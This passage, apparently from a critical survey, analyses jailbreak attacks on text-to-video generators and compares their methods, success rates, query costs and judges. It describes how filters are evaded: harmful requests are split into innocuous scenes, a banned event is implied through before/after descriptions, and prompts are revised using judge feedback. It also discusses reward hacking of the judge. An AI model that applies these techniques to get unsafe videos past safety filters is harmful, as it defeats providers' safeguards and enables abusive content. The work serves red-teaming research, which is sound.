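TEAR formally defines success as a prompt that passes the text judge and a video that fails the video judge, but the success rates in the table count only the video. FLIRT's figures show this, because 57.2% of its attempts succeeded while only 51.4% of its prompts passed the strictest filter. If the pass rates cover the same 390 prompts, FLIRT's success rate under the formal definition is at most 51.4% and TEAR's is at least 71.1%. TEAR's lower bound assumes the worst case, in which the three filters flag different prompts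 and every flagged prompt had produced an unsafe video. The looser count therefore favours FLIRT, and TEAR leads under either definition.

TEAR cites the same hate-speech classifier for its reward and for one of its three evaluation filters. That filter is a less independent test than the other two, because the model was trained to pass it. The other two filters let through similar shares of its prompts, which suggests that this training made little difference.

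An attack also counts as successful whenever GPT-4o classifies the video as harmful, even if the video doesn't show what the request asked for. In a further test, the prompt-writing model had no original request to work from and still succeeded 79.2% of the time on HunyuanVideo and 76.9% on Wan 2.2. Any harmful video is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but an attacker who wants a particular scene would need to count only the videos that show it.

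TEAR was least successful with pornography, succeeding for 29 of 65 requests on HunyuanVideo and 27 of 65 on Wan 2.2, compared with at least 53 of 65 in every other category on both models. Ye and colleagues' tests showed that HunyuanVideo can produce nudity, so TEAR's indirect wording is a more likely cause than the model's inability to generate it. A sequence of innocent steps can add up to a fight, whereas nudity is visible in a single frame and doesn't depend on a sequence. This is only part of the explanation, because gore is also visible in a single frame and TEAR succeeded for 55 and 63 of the 65 gore requests on the two models.

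He and colleagues report that TEAR had success rates of about 85% or more in most categories on three commercial services, Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Ray 2, but below 80% for pornography. Close to 98% of the prompts passed the services' own checks. TEAR did at least as well against these filtered services as against two open models without filters, which may be because the commercial models follow instructions better. He and colleagues suspect that Ray 2 had slightly lower rates because it follows prompts less closely. The prompts also kept most of their success when moved from one generator to another.

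### What the revisions add

Without any revision, TEAR's success rate was 57% to 71%, depending on the generator. It rose quickly over the first three rounds of revision, then more slowly, reaching 83% to 95% after eight. The share of prompts that passed a text filter also rose, from 79–86% to more than 95%. The headline success rates of 82.3% and 80.5% are below the eight-round range, so the main table presumably used fewer rounds.

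TEAR's first draft already reflects all of the training, including the video reward. Its results range from no better than FLIRT's 57% to about 14 points higher. A large part of TEAR's advantage over the adapted image methods therefore comes from the revisions, unless FLIRT and ART would have gained as much from eight more rounds with the same feedback.

As with T2V-OptJail's variants, some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. If a request that has failed so far has an 11% chance of succeeding in each new round, eight rounds raise the total success rate from 57% to 83%. With a 20% chance, they raise it from 71% to 95%. Both calculated curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, like the published ones. Drawing eight fresh prompts from the trained model without feedback would show how much of the gain comes from extra attempts alone.

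The revisions also use the judge that decides whether the attack has succeeded. Qwen3-VL reads the video judge's explanation and can tailor the prompt to what that particular judge flags. T2V-OptJail's search could not do this. A second judge, or people, would have to rate TEAR's final videos to show how much of the gain does not depend on that judge.

### What the temporal reward adds

He and colleagues attribute TEAR's lead of 24 or 25 points to its treatment of time, which the image methods were not designed for. But TEAR differs from those methods in many ways, any of which could produce the lead. It trains on examples that already worked, writes in time order, rewards innocent text, and revises its prompts with a model that analyzes the video.

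To settle the matter, one could train the same model on the same examples without $R_{\text{con}}$, or with only $g_{ic}$ removed, and compare first drafts. The paper's main text reports no such ablation, though it refers to an appendix for ablations of "different parameters". The main text also doesn't give the fine-tuned model's success rate before reinforcement learning, which would at least show the combined effect of the two rewards.

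Any temporal structure in TEAR's prompts more likely comes from the time-ordered examples than from the video reward. The examples teach the model to describe events in sequence, and both $g_r$ and the drift penalty then reward it for continuing to do so. The video reward can teach little about order if VideoReward judges shuffled clips correctly only three times in five. It probably has more effect through $g_{gc}$, which penalises prompts that are worded so innocently that they no longer convey the content of the request.

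TEAR's choice of requests makes an effect of time even harder to see. Its six categories include none of the three in T2VSafetyBench that depend on sequence. A stabbing may unfold over several seconds of video, but one frame is usually enough for a judge to call it violent.

An easy way to check whether the harm depends on frame order would be to shuffle the frames of the successful videos and have GPT-4o judge them again. If it still rates most of them harmful, the harm was in the individual frames. The check works only if the judge uses frame order, which general models do poorly. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 preferred the original clip to the shuffled one 58.9% of the time. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) shows that training can help. Its trained judges' accuracy on questions about order fell toward chance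 when the frames were shuffled and below chance when they were reversed, as expected if the judges were following the sequence.

### Does a coherence reward favour videos that are merely well made?

The formula for $R_{\text{con}}$ adds the two scores, so a high one can make up for a low one. Suppose one prompt produces a smooth, attractive video of an empty park, with scaled scores of −0.5 for matching the balloon request and 2.0 for consistency, for a total of 1.5. Another produces a jerky video with the balloon in it, which scores 1.5 for matching and −0.5 for consistency, for a total of 1.0. Training would favour the park. Capping the sum at 1 would make the two equal, but no cap on the sum can put the balloon ahead. Multiplying the scores, or requiring a minimum match before consistency counts, would avoid the problem.

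During training, the model may learn to choose scenes that generators draw well, but visual quality alone doesn't make a video count as a success in the evaluation. Ordinary prompts presumably allowed HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2 to make many attractive videos, yet GPT-4o rated only 2.6% and 2.3% of the results harmful, respectively. Visual quality could still help an attack by making prohibited content easier to recognise.

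In TEAR's tests of generation settings, attack success rose with the number of denoising steps and levelled off at around 50. Success also varied with the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the video, and was highest at moderate values. Very strong guidance tends to produce harsh, distorted pictures, so this peak suggests that video quality matters as well as how closely the video follows the prompt. He et al. conclude that clearer videos give the judge better information, which helps the model that revises the prompts.

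A video generated with too few denoising steps may also not show the balloon at all, in which case the judge was right to pass it. To separate the two explanations, people could label the prohibited content in the low-step and high-step videos and compare their labels with GPT-4o's. Under either explanation, the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale can change an attack's success rate without any change to the attack, which affects comparisons between published success rates.

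## What does a language model that revises prompts add?

TEAR's revisions raised its success rate, but He and colleagues did not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. Tests of two other attacks on video generators were meant to separate them. A search with feedback beat a similar search without it by about 15 percentage points in one test and 20 in the other, though each comparison has a weakness.

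### One round of the loop

The attacker model writes a prompt, and the target system answers with a refusal or a video. A judge turns the answer into feedback, such as a score or a written criticism, sometimes working from a caption instead of the video itself. The attacker model then writes a new prompt with the old one and the feedback in view. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. (T2V-OptJail's search has this form too, with its loss as the feedback.)

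Suppose the user wants a video of a balloon over a park. A refusal means that a filter caught something, so the next prompt should be less direct, though the refusal usually doesn't show which words triggered the filter. A video of an empty park means that the prompt passed but was too vague. A video of a kite is harder to use, because the judge has to compare it with the original request to notice the mistake. If the service bans kites as well as balloons, a judge that only looks for banned content would count the kite as a success.

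### The loop in attacks on image generators

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) builds the loop from a small language model and a short list of examples. The attacker model, GPT-Neo, reads an instruction and four example prompts, then writes a similar prompt. Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and two classifiers rate the image. If either classifies the image as unsafe, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, and later prompts will imitate it. The attacker model's weights never change, so it adapts only through changes to the examples.

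The rule for replacing examples matters. One rule drops the oldest example, so after a few successes none of the researchers' examples remain and the prompts can drift off the subject. Another replaces only the newest, which keeps the subject stable. A third accepts a new prompt only if it raises the total classifier score.

Over 1,000 rounds against Stable Diffusion 1.4, 85.2% of the prompts from FLIRT's scoring version produced an unsafe picture. The rate was 63.1% for the version that replaces only the newest example. An older method, which writes 1,000 prompts, samples the better ones as examples and writes 1,000 more, reached 33.6%. Both FLIRT versions therefore did better with half as many attempts.

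Repetition explains some of this success, however, because the scoring version tends to reuse an effective prompt once it finds one. Against a version of Stable Diffusion with medium safeguards, 90.8% of the scoring version's prompts succeeded but only 30.8% were unique, so at most 308 different prompts succeeded in 1,000 rounds. The version that replaces only the newest example succeeded 49.8% of the time against the same model, but 96.8% of its prompts were unique, so at least 466 different prompts succeeded.

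*ART* (2024) splits the attacker's work between two models. A vision-language model looks at the latest picture and prompt and writes an instruction for changing the prompt, and a language model carries it out. ART's developers fine-tuned both models before the search on pairs of harmless-looking prompts and unsafe pictures, whereas FLIRT learns during the search. While searching, ART keeps only the latest prompt.

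ART also has no original request. To help protect ordinary users, it looks for innocent prompts that happen to produce unsafe pictures in a chosen category. Over runs of 50 revisions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.25% of its prompts looked safe to four text classifiers and produced at least one unsafe picture out of five. The same was true of 6.27% of ordinary photo captions. The gap reflects both fine-tuning and revision, so it doesn't show how much the 50 revisions added.

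### What the video attacks remember

Three attacks on video generators use the same loop but differ in what they keep from one request to the next. SceneSplit, the method in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, stores its past successes. *SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first posted as VEIL, starts afresh with each request. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose among strategies before the attack begins.

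| Attack | What a revision changes | What carries over to later requests | Generators | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneSplit | One scene of the prompt | Summaries of past successes | Luma Ray2, Hailuo, Veo 2, Kling 1.0, Sora 2 | 68.6–84.1% |
| SPARK | One of three parts of the prompt | Nothing | Pixverse V5, Hailuo 02, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.0 Pro | 52–60% |
| RunawayEvil | The prompt and a supplied picture | Past successes, new strategies and a trained chooser | Open-Sora 2.0, CogVideoX-5B, Wan 2.2, DynamiCrafter | 81–93% |

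The success rates aren't comparable, because the three papers used different requests and different definitions of success. The SPARK paper also tested three open models, which the table leaves out.

**SceneSplit** uses GPT-4o to turn the request into a short sequence of scenes, each meant to look harmless. If the resulting video isn't harmful enough, VideoLLaMA3, a model that analyses video, identifies the scene that shows up most clearly, and GPT-4o makes that scene more explicit. After a refusal there is no video to analyse, so GPT-4o makes a randomly chosen scene less explicit. SceneSplit makes at most 15 attempts, with up to five for each of up to three sequences.

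When an attack works, another language model summarises how the prompt is built, and the program stores the summary with the request's text vector. The program uses that summary to guide a later request if the cosine similarity between the two requests' vectors is at least 0.6. The store starts empty, so the result for one request can depend on which requests came before it.

On 220 requests from T2VSafetyBench, SceneSplit's success rate ranged from 68.6% on Sora 2 to 84.1% on Hailuo. The unchanged prompts succeeded 31% to 41% of the time. RPG-RT, an image-generator attack that fine-tunes its attacker model, succeeded 34% to 62% of the time with the same limit of 15 revisions. Its best result was on Veo 2, the only one of the five services on which the researchers had trained it.

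**SPARK.** Each prompt has three parts: a neutral scene, a sound and a visual style. GPT-4o changes one part at a time and leaves the other two alone. It also rates how suspicious each new prompt looks, and the program discards about 70% of them without generating a video. For the rest, VideoLLaMA2 writes a caption of the video and GPT-4o rates the caption for harm. With $s_V$ for that rating, from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{sim}$ for the similarity between the caption and the original request, the search minimises

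$$\mathcal L=-s_V+0.5\,(1-\mathrm{sim})$$

It stops once the loss is −0.3 or lower. Otherwise, it starts the next round from the best prompt of the current one. It runs for at most three rounds.

SPARK succeeded for 52% to 60% of 700 requests on the four services, compared with 28% to 35% for the unchanged prompts. *Two Frames Matter* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, also reports results for VEIL. Its VEIL figures for pornography are close to those for SPARK, and both papers report 94% on Hailuo. But its overall rate for VEIL on Kling is below 49%, whereas Ying and colleagues report 58% for SPARK.

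**RunawayEvil** targets generators that animate a supplied picture, so it can alter the picture as well as the text. It trains on 5,000 captioned photographs. A language model reads records of past successes and adds new strategies to a library, while reinforcement learning trains a second model to choose a strategy for each picture. The reward is a bonus for an unsafe video, minus penalties for extra steps, suspicious words and visible changes to the picture. During an attack, a planning model looks up similar past successes and writes a picture edit and a matching prompt. This repeats until the judge classifies the video as unsafe or the attempts run out.

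On 200 test photographs, RunawayEvil's success rate averaged 87.6% across four generators and three judges. But the photographs and captions were harmless and any unsafe video counted as a success, so the attack didn't have to preserve the meaning of an original request. The paper's abstract calls the generators commercial, although all four have public weights. RunawayEvil's lead was smaller on MM-SafetyBench, a set of inputs covering 13 kinds of risk, where it succeeded 88% to 96% of the time and three older attacks designed for image generators succeeded 78% to 87% of the time.

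### A better first prompt, more attempts or better revisions?

SceneSplit's ablations on Veo 2 can be put in order, so that each row adds one thing.

| What the attack does | Maximum attempts | Success | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the unchanged request | 1 | 33.1% | |
| Splits the request into scenes | 1 | 42.7% | 9.6 |
| Writes a new split for each attempt | 5 | 46.4% | 3.7 |
| Revises one scene at a time instead | 5 | 60.9% | 14.5 |
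| Starts over with a new split, up to three splits | 15 | 69.1% | 8.2 |
| Consults the store of past successes | 15 | 78.2% | 9.1 |

The better first prompt accounts for 9.6 of the 45.1 points, and revision accounts for 14.5. The last 9.1 points come from learning across requests. Because the store guides how a new request is split, this gain also comes from better starting prompts.

The paper's attempt counts cast some doubt on the 14.5-point difference. The paper reports an average of 2.50 attempts with revision and 3.57 with new splits instead. The 2.50 can't be an average over all requests, because 39.1% of them failed after five attempts and the rest needed at least one, so that average would be at least 2.56. If both averages include only successful requests, at most about 17% of all requests succeeded on the first attempt in the run with new splits, whereas a single split had succeeded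 42.7% of the time. The run with new splits may have started from worse prompts, which would exaggerate what revision adds.

Choosing the right scene to revise seems to matter less than revising at all. The success rate was 54.5% when the program picked a scene at random and 56.4% when it picked the least visible scene. The difference between random choice and the full method is 14 requests out of 220.

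Wang and colleagues tested feedback more directly. Averaged over two generators and three judges, RunawayEvil succeeded 46.2% of the time with one step, 67.3% with ten steps and no feedback, and 87.2% with feedback. The extra steps without feedback added 21 points and feedback added another 20, although the paper describes the benefit of the extra steps as minor. The main text doesn't give the maximum number of steps for the version with feedback, so part of the 20-point gain could come from further attempts.

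Using reinforcement learning to choose strategies helped only a little, much less than adding new ones. With the store of past successes in place, random choice averaged 71.5% and trained choice 74.2%, with no difference on Wan 2.2. Adding newly invented strategies raised the average to 87.2%.

SPARK's main text has no result for the first prompt alone, so it is unclear how much its loop adds. The closest evidence is a test of the stopping threshold on 210 requests.

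| Loss at which the search stops | Average videos per request | Success on the four services |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.5–3.1 | 14–20% |
| −0.3 (default) | 5.1–6.2 | 34–48% |
| −0.7 | 8.1–8.8 | 8–14% |

Going from about three videos to about six seems to help, perhaps because the search no longer stops at a weak video. The drop at −0.7 is strange, since searching longer can't undo an earlier success. The program may have discarded working prompts that missed the strict threshold, or counted them as failures.

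The default row also conflicts with SPARK's main results. On Kling, the same settings gave 34% here and 58% in the main experiment. Chance would rarely move a rate based on 210 requests by more than about seven points. At 34%, SPARK does no better on Kling than the unchanged prompts did in the main experiment, so the reported gain over those prompts needs an independent check.

### Drift from the original request

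Each revision can move the prompt away from the original request. When Ying and colleagues removed the similarity term from SPARK's loss, the success rate fell to between 0% and 2% because the search drifted into unrelated content. Weighting similarity too heavily also hurt, because of the same conflict as in T2V-OptJail's loss.

Even with the default weight, the similarity term alone can't ensure that SPARK's videos match the request. If GPT-4o rates a video 0.8 for harm and the video's caption has zero similarity to the request, the loss is −0.3 and the search stops. The final evaluation may reject such a video, but SPARK will already have stopped searching for a better one.

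SceneSplit's judge scores only harm. When its developers had GPT-4o paraphrase more heavily, the success rate rose from 78.2% to 80.9%, while the average similarity between captions and requests fell from 0.531 to 0.505. The success rate can therefore rise even as the videos match the requests less well. The developers cite the low variance of the similarity scores, 0.0219, as evidence that the method stays on topic, but this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15, which is not especially small relative to an average of 0.53.

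For some requests, drift makes the attack fail completely. Paraphrasing removes the details that identify a particular person or character, so SceneSplit often produces someone who only vaguely resembles the intended target. SceneSplit's 11 test categories don't include public figures or copyright.

*The Price of Consistency* (2026) found a related problem in an attack that combines a picture with text. On Wan 2.2, a larger pool of candidates steadily raised the share that passed the filters, but the success rate rose and fell.

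### Learning to please the judge

SceneSplit uses the same GPT-4o score to end the loop and to define success, so one mistaken score is enough for a false success. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless videos, fifteen independent harmless videos would produce at least one false success 37% of the time, even if the attacker model learned nothing. Feedback could make this worse by steering prompts toward videos the judge tends to misclassify, a form of reward hacking. SPARK is somewhat better protected because the judge in its loop uses captions, while a separate GPT-4 evaluation uses video frames.

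Mehrabi and colleagues tested FLIRT with a faulty judge by randomly flipping some of the classifiers' labels. The scoring version reached 89.0% with 5% of labels flipped and 77.6% with 20%, still ahead of the alternatives. Random errors are easier to withstand than consistent ones, because a search can keep returning to a kind of picture that the classifier always gets wrong. ART's developers tried to limit this by adding judges that they hadn't used to select the training data.

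An attack's measured success rate can vary widely between judges. In the RunawayEvil experiments, the Divide-and-Conquer Attack had a success rate of 11.0% on Wan 2.2 with Qwen-VL as the judge and 41.0% with LLaVA-Next. A revision loop that stops at the first positive verdict would stop much earlier with LLaVA-Next.

### When the attacker model refuses

The attacker model may have its own safety training. When ART's developers needed example instructions for fine-tuning, GPT-4 and most of the other models they tried refused to write them, so the developers used Llama 3 70B. Refusals seem to have hindered the video attacks less, even though those attacks rely on GPT-4o for most of the writing.

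SceneSplit works about equally well with different language models. Its success rate on Veo 2 was 78.2% with GPT-4o, 78.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.4% with Qwen-30B, whose weights are public. A company that trained its own proprietary model to refuse this work would therefore do little to stop the attack.

SPARK's results varied more. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within three points of one another on each service, but the much smaller Qwen-7B reached 20% to 30%, compared with 34% to 48% for GPT-4o. Ying and colleagues conclude that an attacker model needs a certain minimum ability and that ability beyond that makes little difference. But the same model also rates the prompts and captions, so Qwen-7B's lower results may be due to poor rating rather than poor writing.

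Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the newest attacker model in these comparisons, and current models might use feedback better. More informative feedback could also help. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) uses a judge that assesses each response along several dimensions, which gives the attacker model more information per query, but the paper tests attacks on language models and has no results for video.

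## How many queries does an attack need, and what do they cost?

Each revision that a search tests on the target system uses another query, and most queries add the cost of generating a video. The attacks' published settings allow between 9 and 120 queries or videos per request. Papers report averages of roughly 2.5 to 6 for their own methods, but these averages don't all measure the same thing.

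### Five averages from the same attack

Suppose an attacker has four balloon requests and can submit up to ten prompts for each, stopping at the first success. Three requests succeed, after one, two and three prompts. The fourth fails all ten times. An input filter blocks 4 of the 16 prompts, so the service generates 12 videos.

| What the average counts | Average |
|---|---|
| Prompts per request, successful requests only | 2.0 |
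| Videos per request, all requests | 3.0 |
| Prompts per request, all requests | 4.0 |
| Prompts per request, with the failure counted as 11 | 4.25 |
| All prompts divided by the number of successes | 5.3 |

The average number of queries over successful inputs is the least useful average for comparing attacks, because it ignores failures. An attack that succeeds on the first query for 1 request in 100 and fails on the rest has an average of 1. *SceneJail* (2026), which attacks multimodal language models rather than video generators, reports this kind of average. It allows up to 25 queries per input, and on one benchmark its two versions average 2.51 and 2.09 queries per successful input.

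Fang and colleagues use the fourth rule in their comparison on CogVideoX-5B. Every submission counts, blocked or not, the search stops at the first success, and a request that fails all ten queries counts as 11. If $s_B$ is the share of requests that succeed within $B$ queries, their average is

$$\text{average queries}=11-\sum_{B=1}^{10}s_B$$

because a request that succeeds at query $q$ adds to $s_B$ at $11-q$ of the ten budgets. Under this rule, the query average is just another way of writing the success rates, so it isn't separate evidence of efficiency.

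The choice of average can change which attack looks better. T2V-OptJail and the Divide-and-Conquer Attack both average 6.8 queries per request in this test. For successful requests alone, the published figures imply averages of 3.6 for T2V-OptJail and 4.2 for the Divide-and-Conquer Attack. Dividing all queries by the number of successes reverses the order, giving 11.1 for T2V-OptJail and 10.5 for the Divide-and-Conquer Attack, which succeeded more often. This last figure would matter most to an attacker who pays for each query.

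These numbers don't include any queries that T2V-OptJail's search needs to improve prompts through feedback, because this test used fixed lists of prompts.

### What each paper counts

| Attack | What it counts | Most per request | Published average | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-OptJail | No count reported | 120 prompts | None | |
| TempQ-Jail | Prompts submitted, including blocked ones | 10 | 6.3 | Counted as 11 |
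| BSB, the boundary-state search | Videos | 9 | 2.46 | Not stated |
| SceneSplit | Attempts, including blocked ones | 15 | 5.54 | Probably included |
| TEAR | Rounds of revision | 8 | None | |

The limits for T2V-OptJail and BSB follow from their settings, and TEAR's limit is the largest number of revision rounds it tested. Eight rounds can require nine videos, because the first draft needs one too. SPARK's average of five or six videos leaves out the prompts it discards before generating a video.

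Peng and colleagues count the videos BSB generates but not the text search that comes before them. On Veo 3.1, 30.4% of their requests failed. If each had used all nine videos, the failures alone would have brought the average to 2.74, above the published 2.46. So either the average leaves out at least some failures, or many searches stopped early.

*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* doesn't seem to treat failures consistently in its average query counts. The average of 2.50 for the version limited to five attempts can't include every failure, but the full method's average of 5.54 almost certainly does. If the 5.54 covered only successes, fewer than 17% of requests could have succeeded on the first attempt, but the success rate in the paper's one-shot test was 42.7%.

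A blocked query uses generation time only if an output filter stops it, because that filter checks the finished video. In Fang and colleagues' test, most failed queries used generation time because they passed the input filter and produced a harmless video. These made up 72.7% of queries for the Divide-and-Conquer Attack and 88.5% for SPARK.

### The bill for T2V-OptJail

T2V-OptJail tries at most 120 prompts per request (20 rounds of six), so its experiment with 700 requests could have generated up to 84,000 videos on one target system, or 336,000 on all four. Liu and colleagues name the extra queries as a limitation of the method but don't report how many they used.

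The real number was probably lower, since filters blocked some prompts and some searches may have stopped early. The published procedure continues after the first success, though, so an attacker who wants only one video could use fewer queries by stopping there.

On August 9, 2026, Google charged 40 cents per second of video for Veo 3.1 Standard at 720p or 1080p, according to its API price list. At 720p, Veo 3.1 Fast cost 10 cents per second and Veo 3.1 Lite cost 5 cents. Gemini Omni Flash cost about the same as Veo 3.1 Fast.

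It is easy to confuse a price per second with a price per video. In *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the model menu listed 5 cents per video when Google had charged 40 cents for one eight-second clip, which works out to 5 cents per second.

The table shows the cost of eight-second clips at 720p, in US dollars, if the service charges for every query as a finished video.

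| Videos | Veo 3.1 Standard | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 Lite | Waiting time, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 120 | 384 | 96 | 48 | 2 hours |
| 84,000 | 268,800 | 67,200 | 33,600 | 57 days |

The waiting times are rough estimates because they come from a different model. SceneSplit took an average of 323 seconds per request on Veo 2, or about 58 seconds per attempt, including its language models' running time. T2V-OptJail could submit the six prompts of a round together, which would cut the two hours to about 20 minutes if the service allowed it. But it can't run the rounds in parallel, because each starts from the result of an earlier one.

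A determined attacker can afford even the full search for a single request, but repeating it hundreds of times for an experiment is expensive. SceneSplit costs much less because its query budget is smaller. At Veo 2's price of 35 cents per second, its average of 5.54 attempts, each producing an eight-second clip, costs about 16 dollars per request, or 3,400 dollars for all 220 requests. The cost per successful request is about 20 dollars.

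Such estimates go out of date quickly. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reported that Google had lowered the price of Veo 3 from 75 to 40 cents per second and that of Veo 3 Fast from 40 to 15 cents. The same 120 eight-second clips on Veo 3 would have cost 720 dollars before that cut and 384 after it. By August 2026, Veo 3 Fast cost 10 cents per second at 720p.

An open model such as Wan 2.2 has no fee per video, but it takes time on a graphics card. If one clip takes $m$ minutes, reaching T2V-OptJail's limit would take $2m$ hours per request, or $1{,}400m$ hours for 700 requests. At an illustrative ten minutes per clip, the whole experiment would occupy one card for about 19 months.

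### Text and images are much cheaper

The language models that write and revise the prompts add little to these bills. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost 1.50 dollars per million input tokens and 7.50 dollars per million output tokens in the same price list. A call with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output therefore costs 0.3 cents, and one Veo 3.1 Standard clip costs as much as about 1,000 such calls. (A model that reasons at length before answering would use more output tokens.)

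Images also cost much less than video clips. Imagen 4 Fast, one of Google's image generators, cost 2 cents per image, so 160 images cost as much as one Standard clip. AutoPrompt's search uses 684 images for each training prompt, which would cost about 14 dollars at that rate, or the price of four to five Standard clips. An attacker can save a lot of money by doing most of the search on text or images instead of video, if success there predicts success on video.

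### Costs paid once

Some attacks require generating videos for training, before they are used on any request. To train TEAR, He and colleagues needed videos both to select the training examples and to calculate the reward during reinforcement learning. The 4,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning between those two stages used only text. The paper's main text doesn't report how many videos either stage used, so we can't work out what the training cost.

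If training uses $F$ videos and the attacker then makes $R$ requests with $n$ videos each, the full cost per request is

$$n+\frac{F}{R}$$

videos. Suppose that training took 10,000 videos. Spread over TEAR's 390 test requests, this would add about 26 videos to each, far more than the nine needed for a first draft and eight revisions. Over 10,000 requests, it would add only one. TEAR is therefore better suited to a developer who wants to test a model extensively than to an outsider who wants one particular video.

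TempQ-Jail also needs queries up front, because it trains on 450 of them. Spread over its 70 test requests, these add 6.4 queries per request, which roughly doubles its published average. SceneSplit avoids up-front queries by starting with an empty store of past successes, and cites the high cost of video generation as one reason.

### How cost limits the experiments

Researchers pay the same prices as attackers, which limits what they test. Because of cost, SceneSplit's developers trained the main competing method, RPG-RT, only on Veo 2, which may have widened SceneSplit's lead on the other four services. Peng and colleagues also cite cost as their reason for testing BSB's components only on Veo 3.1.

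Attackers can also save compute by generating shorter, lower-resolution videos with fewer denoising steps. Fang and colleagues generated 17 frames per clip, about two seconds, at 480 × 480 pixels and with 20 denoising steps. These settings make thousands of queries practical, but they may lower success rates, since success in TEAR's tests kept rising until about 50 steps and a two-second clip leaves little time for an event to unfold.

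### Limits other than price

A service can also limit how fast a customer submits prompts. Google offers Veo 3.1 only to paying developers and applies tighter rate limits to it because it is a preview model, though the price list doesn't give those limits. With a hypothetical limit of ten videos a day, T2V-OptJail's full search for one request would take 12 days, while BSB's would always finish within a day.

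Repeated refusals could matter more than the price of queries if a provider monitors them and suspends accounts. In the attack papers, a refusal uses up one query from the budget and has no further consequences, so the reported success rates don't show how an attack would perform against such a provider.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that such a policy could change which attack does best. Within ten queries, TempQ-Jail succeeded for 65.4% of requests and TFM, another attack in the comparison, for 20.0%. But their input filter blocked 12.7% of TempQ-Jail's queries, or about 53 over the 70 requests, and none of TFM's.

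If the service closes an account after ten refusals, and the refusals are evenly spread, an attacker using TempQ-Jail would lose the account after about 13 requests, with eight or nine successes. An attacker using TFM would keep the account through all 70 requests and succeed on 14 of them. However, TFM would use about 45 queries per success, compared with 9 for TempQ-Jail, so each video would cost much more.

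## Can cheaper stand-ins replace the target generator during the search?

An attacker can avoid most of the cost of generating videos by searching on a surrogate, a cheaper model that predicts how the target system would respond to a prompt. Two attacks from 2026 do this. BSB searches in text, using language models to guess what a video would show, and generates a few videos to check the guesses. TempQ-Jail starts with 40 candidate prompts per request and uses small neural networks to decide which to submit first.

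### A before and an after

BSB is designed for events. Suppose a service allows balloons but bans showing anyone inflating one. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) replaces the part of the request that describes the banned event with two descriptions, one of the moment before and one of the moment after. These might be a child holding a limp balloon and the same child holding a round one, with no mention of inflating it. Video services accept a single prompt, so Peng and colleagues combine the two descriptions into one.

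The attack relies on the generator adjusting all the frames together, so that the start and end of the clip both constrain the middle. The obvious way for a smooth video to get from the limp balloon to the round one is for the child to blow it up. But the clip could also cut from one scene to the other, or the balloon could swell with nobody touching it.

### The tree search

The first pair of descriptions may not work, so BSB looks for better ones with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a pair of descriptions, and each branch is a way of rewriting that pair, with at most four branches per node. The program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

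$$\text{UCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of rewrite $a$ at node $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has chosen that rewrite, and $c$ is 1.4. When it reaches a pair with untried rewrites, it creates one new pair, scores it, and uses the score to update every node on the path back to the root.

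Suppose the program has visited the root 20 times. One rewrite has 12 visits and an average score of 0.60, and another has 3 visits and an average of 0.50. The second has a higher UCT value (1.90 versus 1.30) because it has fewer visits, so the program tries it next.

A stage has at most 30 of these simulations, which isn't many for a method that explores this much. If one rewrite at the root had a steady average of 0.8 and the other three had 0.4, the best one would get only 13 or 14 of the 30 visits. A stage can also end early, as soon as three pairs reach preset thresholds. BSB then submits those three, which may not be the best that a longer search would find.

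### Scoring a video that doesn't exist

BSB scores each pair without generating a video. A language model reads the two descriptions and writes down what it thinks happens between them. The reward is

$$R=F\,(0.5\,S+0.5\,H)$$

$F$ is 1 if both descriptions pass Llama Guard 3, a text filter that anyone can run locally, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the cosine similarity between the inferred event and the original request, and $H$ is a language model's rating of how harmful the inferred event is. Three pairs for the balloon request might score as follows.

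| Pair | Inferred event | $F$ | $S$ | $H$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limp balloon, then round balloon | The child inflates it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Limp balloon, then a shop and a round balloon | The child buys another | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Limp balloon, then a child out of breath from blowing | The child inflates it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The filter term multiplies the rest of the reward, so a blocked pair always scores zero. T2V-OptJail's loss instead adds the filter penalty to its other terms, so a blocked prompt could in principle still be selected.

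The local filter checks the two descriptions separately, while the service's filter receives them in one prompt, where the connection between them is easier to detect.

The reward is higher for pairs from which a language model can infer the banned event, so a provider might be able to filter incoming prompts by running the same inference on them. The better a pair scores on $S$ and $H$, the easier it should be for this filter to catch. Peng and colleagues call for defences that consider how content changes over time, but their main experiments don't include this filter.

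### Checks on real videos

At the end of each stage, the program submits up to three of the best pairs to the target system. VideoLLaMA2 checks each result for a refusal message or a black screen and captions any usable video. The program scores the caption the same way it scored the inferred event. If a video succeeds, the program stops. Otherwise, the pair with the best video score becomes the root of a new tree. The search runs for at most three stages.

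A request therefore uses at most 90 simulations and nine videos. Each simulation takes about three calls to a language model, for the rewrite, the inferred event and the harm rating.

### BSB on four services

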